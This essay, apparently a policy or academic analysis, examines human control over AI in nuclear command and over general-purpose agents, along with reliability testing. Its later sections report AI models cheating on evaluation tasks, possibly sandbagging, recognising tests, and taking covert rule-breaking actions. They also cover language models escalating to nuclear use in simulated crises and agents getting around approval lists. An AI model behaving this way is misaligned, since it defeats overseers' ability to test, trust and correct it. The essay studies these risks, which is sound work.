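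Automated warning is dangerous because the system may have no information beyond its inputs. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, and the screens showed a Soviet attack. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack real, since a realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack. The officers on duty checked with the satellite and radar stations, which showed no attack. An AI system linked to those stations might also have detected the mismatch, so Lin's conclusion depends on how engineers connect the system. But they would have to plan that link beforehand, while officers can decide to telephone the stations during an alert.

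Attribution means identifying the attacker. Seeing a missile rise from the ocean is not enough to tell whose submarine fired it, and a bomb in a harbor gives even less evidence of who is responsible. If a model estimates an 85 percent probability that one country is responsible, that estimate will heavily influence whom the leader retaliates against, yet few leaders could tell whether the correct figure was 50 percent.

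Time estimates have a subtler effect. A president who hears "six minutes" will decide differently from one who hears "twenty," even if everything else on the screen is the same. Feaver thought the best reforms to nuclear command gave the President and advisers more time to deliberate. An estimate that is too short cuts that time, and the President may never learn that it was wrong. The pressure to decide quickly also depends on the weapons. Lin notes that missiles in fixed silos create pressure to launch before the enemy's warheads land, and that a state without such missiles would be less exposed to false alarms. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that military uses of AI may push states toward such early launches.

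Lin combines these steps in one example. Software processes satellite and radar data without human involvement, then gives the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. A human makes the final choice, so this technically satisfies promises to keep a human in the loop or in political control. Lin finds this "hardly reassuring" because the leader knows only what the software supplies.

Commentators tend to describe the Lima text as covering more than it does. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites it as evidence of a growing consensus on human judgment in the "authorization or execution" of launches, though the Lima sentence does not mention execution. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* calls it "much simpler" than the American text but still describes it as keeping a human in the loop. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*,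 write that it echoes the 2022 joint paper. It shares that paper's theme but leaves out the stages where armed forces are most likely to use AI. An interview in War on the Rocks describes the Pentagon's AI effort as focused on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and back-office work, and the first two feed directly into decisions.

### What makes control meaningful

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularized the phrase "meaningful human control" to exclude cases where a person presses a button without knowing what it does. Lin prefers a phrase like this to "in the loop" because, even undefined, it directs attention to what the human is supposed to contribute. The most influential philosophical account is Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (2018). It draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral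 responsibility, in which people control their actions if the process that produces those actions responds to reasons and is their own.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for human control. The first, "tracking," requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A landmine fails this condition because the people who laid it wanted to stop enemy soldiers, but it will explode just as readily under a farmer ten years after the war. The second, "tracing," requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. A weapon fails this condition if no one who deploys it can predict what it will do, and the designers, who do understand it, take no responsibility for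 its use.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. This is an advantage of the account, because it can explain what is wrong with Lin's automated chain even though a human has the final say. But it also means that a machine could in principle launch nuclear weapons without anyone's approval and still be under meaningful human control, if it tracked the right reasons and someone answered for it. The governments that made the pledges clearly wanted to exclude that. One defense of their position is that nobody could show that a machine would track the right reasons in a nuclear war, because there has never been one between nuclear powers to test it on. Lin's defense is that decisions about nuclear use need wisdom, compassion and mercy, and that computers have shown little progress toward these.

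Herman Veluwenkamp argued in "Reasons for Meaningful Human Control" (2022) that the tracking condition is ambiguous, because it does not say whether the system should follow the reasons that actually move people or the reasons that ought to move them. If a leader orders a nuclear strike out of spite, software that carries out the order follows the leader's actual motive, while software that refuses follows better reasons but takes the decision away from a human. The pledges seem to favor the first reading, because they promise only that humans will decide, not that they will decide well. Scott Robbins argues more broadly in "The Many Meanings of Meaningful Human Control" (2024) that writers use the phrase for quite different arrangements, which place the human at different points in the process.

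Tracing, too, is limited in this setting, because holding someone responsible after a nuclear war would be small comfort. Its requirement that somebody understand the system before anyone relies on it is still useful.

### A leader who approves everything

Consider a president who has accepted every recommendation the warning software has ever made, in exercises and in real alerts. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether she controls anything. If the software has always been right, a careful president would also have approved everything. What matters is what she would have done if it had been wrong. The chance of a launch on a false alarm is

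P(software wrongly recommends launch) × P(leader approves the wrong recommendation).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software would wrongly recommend a launch in one crisis out of 1,000. A president who catches half of these errors halves the risk, while one who approves every recommendation doesn't reduce it. So a rough measure of control is the difference between the rates at which a president approves correct and wrong recommendations. By that measure, a president who tossed a coin would have no more control than one who always agreed, even though she would overrule the software half the time.

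Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output even against one's own judgment or other evidence, reduces this difference. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in "Bending the Automation Bias Curve" (2024), a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and some received advice said to come from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge deferred to it too much, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's described competence also affected the results.

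This seems encouraging for governments, which can train their officers, but a smaller trial from 2025 gives less reason for confidence. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, to diagnose six medical cases with help from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85 percent for the others. The two results are compatible, since 20 hours of training may not put someone among Horowitz and Kahn's most knowledgeable participants.

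The stakes in both experiments were far lower than those facing a president during an apparent attack, and other research suggests that people grow warier of algorithms as the stakes rise. A president might therefore resist a machine that recommends nuclear war more than a doctor resists a mistaken diagnosis. But a leader who accepts a mistaken all-clear too readily also weakens positive control, and an all-clear is the message that people most want to believe. The risk of deference is probably greater lower down the chain of command, among officers who handle many alerts a day. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) reports a similar concern about military targeting, where the volume of data may leave people without the time and autonomy to assess the software's recommendations.

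An armed force could plant wrong AI recommendations in exercises and count how many its staff catch. Airport security systems sometimes run a similar test, inserting the image of a fake weapon into the X-ray of a real bag to see whether the screener notices. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI's military consequences "run through organizations" more than through the abilities of any one model. Whether staff catch errors depends on how an organization trains its people and treats those who object.

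A president who always agrees with the software satisfies the Lima sentence on human control. She also counts as in the loop, because nothing happens without her approval. But she has control only if she could have found grounds to refuse, which requires at least one source of evidence that does not pass through the software.

### A model that writes the list

Planners write the President's options long before any crisis, so a leader has always been limited to choosing among options that other people wrote. A defender of AI planning can fairly ask what would change if a model wrote them.

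How much control people keep depends partly on how long they have to check the AI's output. Lin considers AI less risky for choosing targets before a conflict, when people can examine the output, than for choosing them in real time. He also thinks AI is better suited to tasks with a clear standard of success, such as finding the best flight path for a cruise missile, than to recommending courses of action, which nobody can mark right or wrong. Much of the existing control would therefore remain if a model helped planners draft options over several months, but not if it composed new options during a ten-minute emergency call, when nobody could review what it had left out. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries about algorithm-generated menus that neglect "creative, human-centered solutions."

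*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study of simulated crises, gives this worry some support. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models saw the options described in words, without numerical rankings.

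The options included eight kinds of concession, from minimal ones to surrender, and no model chose any. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of choices. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. When one side made a nuclear signal or took a more severe nuclear action, its opponent de-escalated a quarter of the time.

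The 95 percent figure that AI Frontiers cited for this study matches Payne's figure for games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signaling, which includes alerts and threats as well as use. The figures for tactical use count each model separately. Each model took a leader's seat 14 times, so the percentages come to 32 uses out of 42, which means that one or both sides used nuclear weapons in at least 16 of the 21 games. Full strategic war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because Payne's simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents. In both cases GPT-5.2 had already chosen a drastic nuclear step.

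Deadlines appeared to change behavior sharply. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. It would have seemed cautious if tested only in open-ended scenarios. But Payne acknowledges that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the study can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario.

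There are other reasons for caution about these results. With 14 appearances per model, a single game moves a percentage by seven points. The tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people given the same roles would have behaved better. The prompts gave the leaders personalities, including a taste for risk, and the games had winners, which may reward aggression more than real diplomacy does. But Payne cites two 2024 studies that found escalatory tendencies in other models, and one found the models more aggressive than national security experts. These studies make it less likely that his result is a fluke of one game design.

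Payne's models acted as leaders. Applying the findings to a model that drafts options is an inference, because choosing from a list and writing one are different tasks. But if a model never selects a concession when one is available, a planner has good reason to check whether it would include one in a list it drafted, since a leader can't choose an option she doesn't know about. A human-control pledge would cover this case only if it covered informing decisions.

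### An order given in advance

Instructions based on a 1957 presidential authorization let the American armed forces use nuclear weapons when the "urgency of time and circumstances" clearly ruled out a decision by the President. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders held such authority at various times between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. This practice, called pre-delegation, protected positive control in case an enemy killed the President or cut communications, but gave up some negative control. Commanders with this authority had to have everything needed to give a valid order, so an unauthorized order from one of them would also have looked valid to everyone below.

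If software replaced the commander and judged whether the condition had been met, supporters could say that a human still decides, because the President chose the response in advance and the software only checks a fact. This argument is more persuasive the more mechanical the condition is. It is stronger for "Sensors of three kinds register nuclear explosions over five cities" than for "The urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a presidential decision, which leaves almost everything to interpretation. A machine that applied the second condition would in effect be deciding.

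Narrow conditions have a different weakness. The person writing them can't foresee every situation in which they will apply. Feaver and Geers point out that it is hard to know in advance what one would want in a scenario one can only dimly imagine. Under a plan from the 1960s, if the United States was attacked and the President was dead or missing, it could have responded with full nuclear strikes on both the Soviet Union and China. In 1968, Johnson's advisers recommended making the response adjustable to whichever country was responsible. A commander holding the old orders might have hesitated after noticing that only one country had attacked, but nothing in those orders would have made software stop.

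A president who pre-delegates launch authority could cancel the order in peacetime, and Feaver and Geers count the President's ability to resume command once communications return as an advantage of pre-delegation. But the order takes effect only when communications have failed, and nobody can cancel it then. The Soviet Perimeter system left the last step at that point to duty officers.

Some leaders may still find automation attractive. In survey experiments with British members of Parliament and the public, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz reported in 2025 that automated launch systems could make nuclear threats more credible, because the leader making the threat had less room to back down. A state that automated its launch systems for this reason would be giving up control on purpose.

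It is debatable whether an advance order breaks the Lima pledge if a machine judges when its conditions are met, because "the decision to use" could mean either the original order or the moment of launch. The arrangement would violate the clearer 2022 formula, because software would do the critical work of informing and executing the decision with no human involved.

### "Stop an incoming nuclear attack"

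In the 2024 TIME article *The Promise and Peril of AI*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil asks how much discretion an AI system should have if humans authorize it to "stop an incoming nuclear attack." He notes that a system general enough to do this could also be used for offense.

A human did authorize the system to pursue a goal, but left the means open. The system might shoot down missiles in flight, which few would object to. It might also disable the enemy's launch computers or destroy launchers that have not yet fired, and to the enemy either would look like the start of a war. Lin describes a milder version, in which an AI system authorized to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites hits some that the enemy uses for its nuclear forces. That system would have no connection to nuclear command, and a human-control pledge limited to nuclear decisions would not cover it, but it could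 still start a nuclear crisis.

Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains to computers from the 2030s, so that machines will partly make "human" decisions, and he would rather make AI systems safe than rely on an unstable line between humans and AI. His timetable is speculative, and the example supports a more modest conclusion. If the humans approve both the goal and a short list of permitted means, and the system has to ask before going beyond the list, their authorization determines much more of what happens. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the goal alone conveys too little of people's reasons for the system to track them.

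### Controlling a system that keeps acting

Kimball's article on nuclear risks also quotes a July 2026 warning from leading technologists that automating AI research might produce systems beyond people's ability "to understand or control." The warning was about control of the systems themselves, not of any single decision. Controlling a general-purpose AI system means being able to direct, correct and stop it while it keeps acting.

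Suppose a company gives an agent a weekend to move its customer records to new servers. The staff can direct the agent if their instructions, including the limits they set, shape what it does. They can correct it if an engineer who notices on Saturday that it is copying files it doesn't need can change its instructions, and it follows the new ones from then on. They can stop it if they can halt the agent and everything it has set going, including scheduled jobs, other agents and any copies of itself.

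Human control of an AI system shares some requirements with human control of nuclear weapons. Both need a settled authority, since somebody has to be entitled to give instructions and others have to be unable to. Both need a power to stop. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight, so nuclear negative control has to come before launch, whereas an engineer can often halt an AI agent partway through a task. Both also need a responsible person who understands what the system can do, which is the tracing condition. Being able to direct an agent also resembles positive control, because it amounts to assurance that the agent does what its owner orders.

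Nuclear launches and AI agents differ in what the human has to control. A launch is a single, rare decision with enormous consequences, and a state can give it the full attention of its leader. An agent takes a long series of small steps, most of them trivial. Suppose the agent moving the records runs 2,000 commands over the weekend. If an engineer spent 30 seconds on each, approving them would take nearly 17 hours, and by the end she would probably be approving them without reading. Feaver described a similar "paradox of control" in nuclear forces: the more tightly superiors restrict their subordinates, the stronger the subordinates' incentive to find work-arounds that their superiors don't know about. An engineer who tires of approval requests may give the agent blanket permission.

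Nuclear weapons and AI agents also differ in what happens when the human in control is inattentive. A nuclear weapon does nothing until a valid order arrives, and its locks are there to keep it that way, while a running agent keeps acting until it finishes or someone intervenes. Correcting a system while it operates has almost no nuclear counterpart. Engineers repair a command system between crises, and nobody expects to change a missile's purpose in flight, but users routinely change an agent's task as it works.

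The 2022 formula is a better starting point for general-purpose AI than the Lima sentence, though the Lima sentence is easier for rivals to remember. The Lima sentence protects one decision, and protecting any one of an agent's decisions would not secure the rest. The 2022 formula covers a sequence of actions and calls for human control of the critical ones. An engineer could apply it by letting the agent run freely on routine steps and requiring human approval before it deletes backups, spends money or opens a connection to an outside network. Kimball proposes comparable automated "firebreaks" for nuclear command, which would block AI-enabled actions leading to escalation.

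Listing the critical steps that need human approval is harder for an AI agent than for a nuclear launch. The steps between a radar and a launch crew are known, and officials could at least try to write down which are critical. An agent with general abilities can get around such a list by reaching the same result in ways its owners did not think of. If they require approval for deleting a file but not for overwriting it, the requirement does little to protect the file's contents.

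## Reliability: what can be shown by testing

An engineer who lets an agent run between approvals relies on it for every step in between, and an officer who sees only the alerts that software passes on relies on the software to pass on the right ones. Whether that is wise depends on the system's reliability, which is the probability that it does what its makers specified under stated conditions. Nuclear engineers have quantified reliability for decades, and they treat it separately from safety.

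*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, defines a weapon's reliability as the probability that it performs as its designers intended or as the military requires. Safety means preventing a nuclear detonation in all circumstances except when the President directs one. Reliability and safety correspond to "always" and "never" in the always/never dilemma.

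Command systems face this dilemma too. A warning system has to report a real attack without raising false alarms. If engineers raise the threshold at which a sensor reports a missile, it gives fewer false alarms but misses more real launches. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, the engineer Jason Weaver describes the same trade-off inside the weapon. In the late 1950s, his predecessors at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, wanted missile warheads to have an additional switch that would close only when it sensed the right flight conditions. The Army objected that one more switch would make the warheads less reliable.

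### One in a billion, one in a million

The Department of Defense sets three limits for every American warhead:

- In normal conditions, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- In an accident such as a plane crash, a fire or a lightning strike, the chance must not exceed one in a million per accident.
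- If the weapon's conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

According to its foreword, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters 2020 Handbook* (2020) is unofficial and "neither authoritative nor directive." But Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, set essentially the same limits in 1968, and Weaver writes that the laboratories and the military still follow them.

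Walske also specified what the odds referred to. Some agencies had quoted figures without making clear whether they applied to one weapon or the whole arsenal, or to one year or the weapon's lifetime. Others had multiplied by the chance of an accident, which makes any weapon look safer. Walske's one-in-a-million limit assumes that the plane carrying the weapon has already crashed. Failure rates for AI need to be defined as carefully. If an agent runs 2,000 commands each weekend, one failure per 1,000 commands means about two failures a weekend.

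These limits apply to the warhead, not the launch. The Department of Defense safety standards require "positive measures" to prevent inadvertent launches and deliberate unauthorized ones, but they give no probability.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose testers run a system *n* times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate that would make a clean record less than 5 percent likely. Setting

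(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

and solving for small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article with the apt title "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

300 clean runs show only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million clean runs, and one in a billion takes about three billion. The same rule applies to time. Three years without a false alarm show only that a warning system gives fewer than about one a year. That limit is too weak because real attacks are so rare. If the true rate were one false alarm a year, and the chance of a real attack were one in 1,000 a year (an invented figure), there would be about 1,000 false alarms for every real attack.

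The rule assumes that the trials are independent, so that each one adds new information, and that they resemble the conditions in which people will use the system. If either assumption fails, three million clean runs may provide very little evidence of reliability.

### Design in place of trials

No one can crash three million bombers to test the safety of the weapons they carry. When Sandia set up a safety department in the late 1960s, its engineers concluded that too few weapons had been in accidents to estimate the odds meaningfully, and that possible accidents were too varied to test. They studied how the parts behaved when they burned or broke. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, circuit boards melted and shorted, and switches closed on impact. The engineers filled a room with burned boards to show to managers and visiting officials.

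Their new design put the parts needed for detonation inside a barrier that blocks electrical energy. A gate in the barrier, called a strong link, opens only when it receives a complex pattern of pulses that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. A wrong pattern locks it shut. Modern weapons have two strong links. One requires a pattern that a person must enter and that the weapon doesn't store, and the other requires evidence that the weapon is on its intended flight path. A hot enough fire will destroy any barrier, so the designers also included a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails at a much lower temperature, which disables the weapon before the fire breaches the barrier.

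This design reduces the testing needed because engineers can multiply the failure probabilities of independent subsystems. Two subsystems that each fail once in 1,000 accidents will fail together once in a million. By the rule of three, each subsystem needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, so 6,000 trials can replace roughly three million.

The saving disappears if one cause can defeat both subsystems. If one accident in 10,000 does this, the weapon's protection fails in about one accident in 9,900, even if each subsystem is very reliable on its own. Something like this happened in 1961, when a B-52 broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its bombs, and a single low-voltage switch prevented a detonation. Weaver warns that true independence is harder to achieve in more complex systems.

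The one-in-a-million figure therefore depends on understanding the physics as much as on tests. Engineers know the temperature at which a metal melts, and that temperature is the same in fires they have never staged.

### Software that learns from examples

Both assumptions are weak for a machine-learned system in nuclear warning. Tests on a thousand variations of one simulated attack are not a thousand independent trials, because a model that misreads one will probably misread most of the others. Similarly, if a single model interprets both satellite and radar data in use, one mistaken pattern in the model can corrupt both readings at once, which defeats the purpose of having two kinds of sensor.

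The trials can't closely resemble real use either, because there has never been a nuclear war between nuclear powers. Missile tests and space launches give engineers plenty of real heat signatures, so they can test whether software detects a single rocket. But nobody has recordings of several hundred missiles rising at once while the attacker jams radars and blinds satellites. Developers would have to use simulations to train and test the software for that case, and the results would be only as good as the simulations' assumptions about the enemy.

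An enemy can also alter the inputs. A failure rate is an average over the situations testers tried, but an adversary looks for the worst one. If one input in a billion makes a system fail and an enemy finds it, the failure rate during the attack may be close to 100 percent. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this in "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" (2023). They trained a program to exploit KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, and the program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo. It won by luring KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged, and human amateurs could easily beat the winning program. Thousands of ordinary games would not have revealed the weakness. The nuclear odds remain valid partly because lightning does not search for the pattern that opens a strong link.

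Understanding could in principle make up for the missing trials, as it did for warheads, but engineers don't yet understand learned systems well enough. Lin explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that a person who inspects an advanced model's numbers generally can't turn them into rules that make sense. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this with nuclear inspections. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside, and experts on both sides could check the measurement. Fujimoto and Benz judge that no comparable method can detect an AI system's harmful behavior in advance, and that research into the inner workings of models can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

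### Long tasks, short of certainty

Frontier models have nonetheless become much more dependable on long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 16 hours or more at a 50 percent success rate, though METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable. The technology writer Ramez Naam gives a figure of about 4 hours at 80 percent in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent.

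The estimates are rough. Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent.

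Even an 80 percent success rate is far below the nuclear figures. METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. For Claude Mythos Preview, that chance is 50 percent at 16 hours and 80 percent at 4 hours. If the curve kept that shape, a 99 percent success rate would correspond to tasks of about ten minutes. A failure rate of one in a million would correspond to tasks of less than a tenth of a second, which is too short to be meaningful. METR built the measure to compare models, and it does not support claims about very rare failures.

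Success also drops in messier settings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. Across tasks of all lengths, success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. From such company data, Naam estimates that models reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He concludes that the famous charts badly mislead people about real work. He seems right about the level of success, although OpenAI's rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled in seven months.

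Reliability is hard to test partly because the answers are hard to check. In November 2026 METR researchers published new measurements using longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). One task was to design new tests of AI. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Advising a president in a crisis seems closer to that task than to writing a program, which testers can check by running it.

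All of these figures belong on the "always" side, because they measure how often a model finishes its work but don't measure what happens when it fails. An agent that fails half of its tasks by giving up is far less dangerous than one that fails one task in 1,000 by deleting the backups. A safety limit for agents would have to count harmful failures separately, as the Pentagon does for warheads.

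### When the system can recognize the test

A warhead has no aims, so it can fail only by not doing what its designers specified. A misaligned AI system can be highly competent and still pursue aims its designers didn't specify, and a high test score doesn't rule that out. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes many cases of GPT-5 cheating on tasks during a pre-release evaluation. A scorer who looked only at the final answer might have counted some of those cases as successes. METR found the cheating by having an AI system review the model's written reasoning.

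METR also had to ask whether GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. It judged this unlikely, based partly on its review of the model's reasoning and partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist. Nuclear engineers don't have this problem with a circuit board, which burns the same way whether or not it is being tested. A model may be able to tell a test from real use (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and may then behave better in the test.

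In "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated" (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both the model and the humans did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats. The study shows that models can make this distinction when asked, but not that they notice unprompted or act on it.

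Bronson Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding what it had done ("Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training," 2025). The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. They could not rule out that the awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

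This changes the arithmetic. If a model recognizes a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those, only the other tests carry any information, and the bound becomes

3 / ((1 − *r*) × *n*).

If a model passes 300 test runs but recognizes 90 percent of them as tests, the testers effectively have 30 trials, and the true failure rate could be as high as 10 percent. If it recognizes every test, the clean runs are no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The testers don't know the recognition rate *r*, so they can't correct for it.

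### Reliable parts and reliable people

The odds don't carry over to frontier models, but the design method partly does, because operators can test the barriers around a model even if they can't establish odds for the model itself. An agent that lacks the password to the backup server can't log in with it to delete the backups, whatever its aims. Operators can also copy a warhead's weak link by giving the agent access that lapses as soon as the monitoring software stops. Weaver suggested extending fail-safe design from warheads to command systems. Lin likewise favors AI functions that people can separate from the rest of a nuclear system, so that the rest keeps working when the AI fails.

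Multiplying the failure probabilities of several barriers is much less safe, because an agent can look for ways around all of them. An agent that gets past one barrier may use what it learned on the next, so their failures are no longer independent. In nuclear security, where thieves and saboteurs pose a similar problem, the Department of Defense relies more on mock attacks against its own defenses than on probabilities.

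The Pentagon also applies the word "reliability" to people, in a different sense. Its personnel reliability program uses security investigations, medical checks and interviews to screen everyone who handles nuclear weapons for qualities such as loyalty, judgment and trustworthiness. Supervisors reassess these people periodically and remove those who fall short. Even then, at least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, each able to notice if the other does something wrong. Nobody expects an interview to prove that an officer's chance of betrayal is only one in a million. An officer, like a model, may also behave better when someone is watching.

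This is the closer precedent for a general-purpose agent, whose aims matter as much as its skill. It suggests limited access, continued observation after deployment and a second party who can object. The second party should not be a copy of the same model, since a copy would probably share the original's faults.

### Reliability in the pledges and in military policy

No state's pledge of human control mentions reliability. China's 2025 white paper comes closest, with a reference to "reliable" technical means, but that passage is not about AI. A state could therefore keep its pledge while giving its leader warnings from untested software.

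Rules on conventional military AI cover reliability in more detail. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, as revised in January 2023, requires realistic testing to show that a weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who take countermeasures. It also requires designs that minimize the probability and consequences of failures leading to unintended attacks. Any AI in these weapons must follow the department's ethical principles, one of which is that AI be "reliable," with explicit, well-defined uses and testing within those uses throughout the system's life.

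The United States' 2023 Political Declaration on military AI has almost the same clause, and adds that states should monitor systems that keep learning, to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. Lin points out that the declaration leaves each state to decide what words such as "appropriate" mean.

These clauses fit a missile-detection program better than a frontier model, because a general-purpose model has no single well-defined use to test. An armed force could still define a narrow task for the model and test it on that task. But the directive requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and it does not address a weapon's own software behaving differently when it detects that it is being tested.

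## Unintended behavior: accident, malfunction and misaligned aims

Reliability figures leave out what a system does when it fails. Unintended behavior is behavior that those responsible for a system did not want or foresee, whatever its cause. For a weapon, those responsible include its designers, its operator, the operator's commander and the state they all act for. They can want different things, so one of them may intend an act that horrifies the others.

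### Four ways for a missile battery to go wrong

Suppose a state guards a port with a missile battery that can track and fire at approaching aircraft and drones. The battery could do something unwanted in at least four ways.

| What happens | Did the equipment meet its specification? | Whose intentions it defeats | What happens if someone blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm: the radar reports a flock of geese as a bomber | Possibly, since no part has to break | Everyone's | The radar makes the same mistake when the geese return |
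| Malfunction: a stuck relay launches a missile | No | Everyone's | Nothing more, once a technician replaces the relay |
| Unauthorized human action: a lieutenant fires at a plane he has orders to leave alone | Yes | The commander's and the state's | He may look for another way |
| Misaligned system: software trained on a score for drones destroyed lets them come close, where it hits more of them | Possibly, since its score is high | Everyone's | It may find another way, such as wasting its long-range shots |

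The lieutenant's case differs from the others in whose intentions the failure defeated, because he got what he wanted. The geese and the drones don't differ in that way, but they do differ in what can happen after a fix. A repaired relay stays repaired, while a person or system that tends toward some result may reach it another way.

False alarms and malfunctions also overlap, because a malfunction is one possible cause of a false alarm. In June 1980 a failed computer chip made American warning screens show Soviet missiles that did not exist. The 1979 training tape had much the same effect, though every computer was working properly.

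If the battery shoots down a foreign plane, that plane's government will care most about whether the state meant to do it, and may have no way to find out. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes this problem for cyberattacks. In it, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled attack on the other country's nuclear command systems. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or be taken over by an intruder, and the targeted country might struggle to tell an accident from an ordered attack.

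### What the military texts require

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), aims to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements." Its glossary defines these, roughly, as uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. The definition depends mainly on what commanders and operators intend. It leaves the lieutenant's case unclear, since he meant to hit the plane and his commander did not. If the commander had ordered the shot against his government's wishes, the definition would hardly apply.

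The directive's account of failure fits broken equipment better than misaligned software. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 version's list of causes, which includes human error, coding errors, jamming and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield." Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new version also contains such a list. The 2012 list is open-ended, but nothing on it describes software that effectively pursues the wrong result. The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system, though that boundary is in doubt. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

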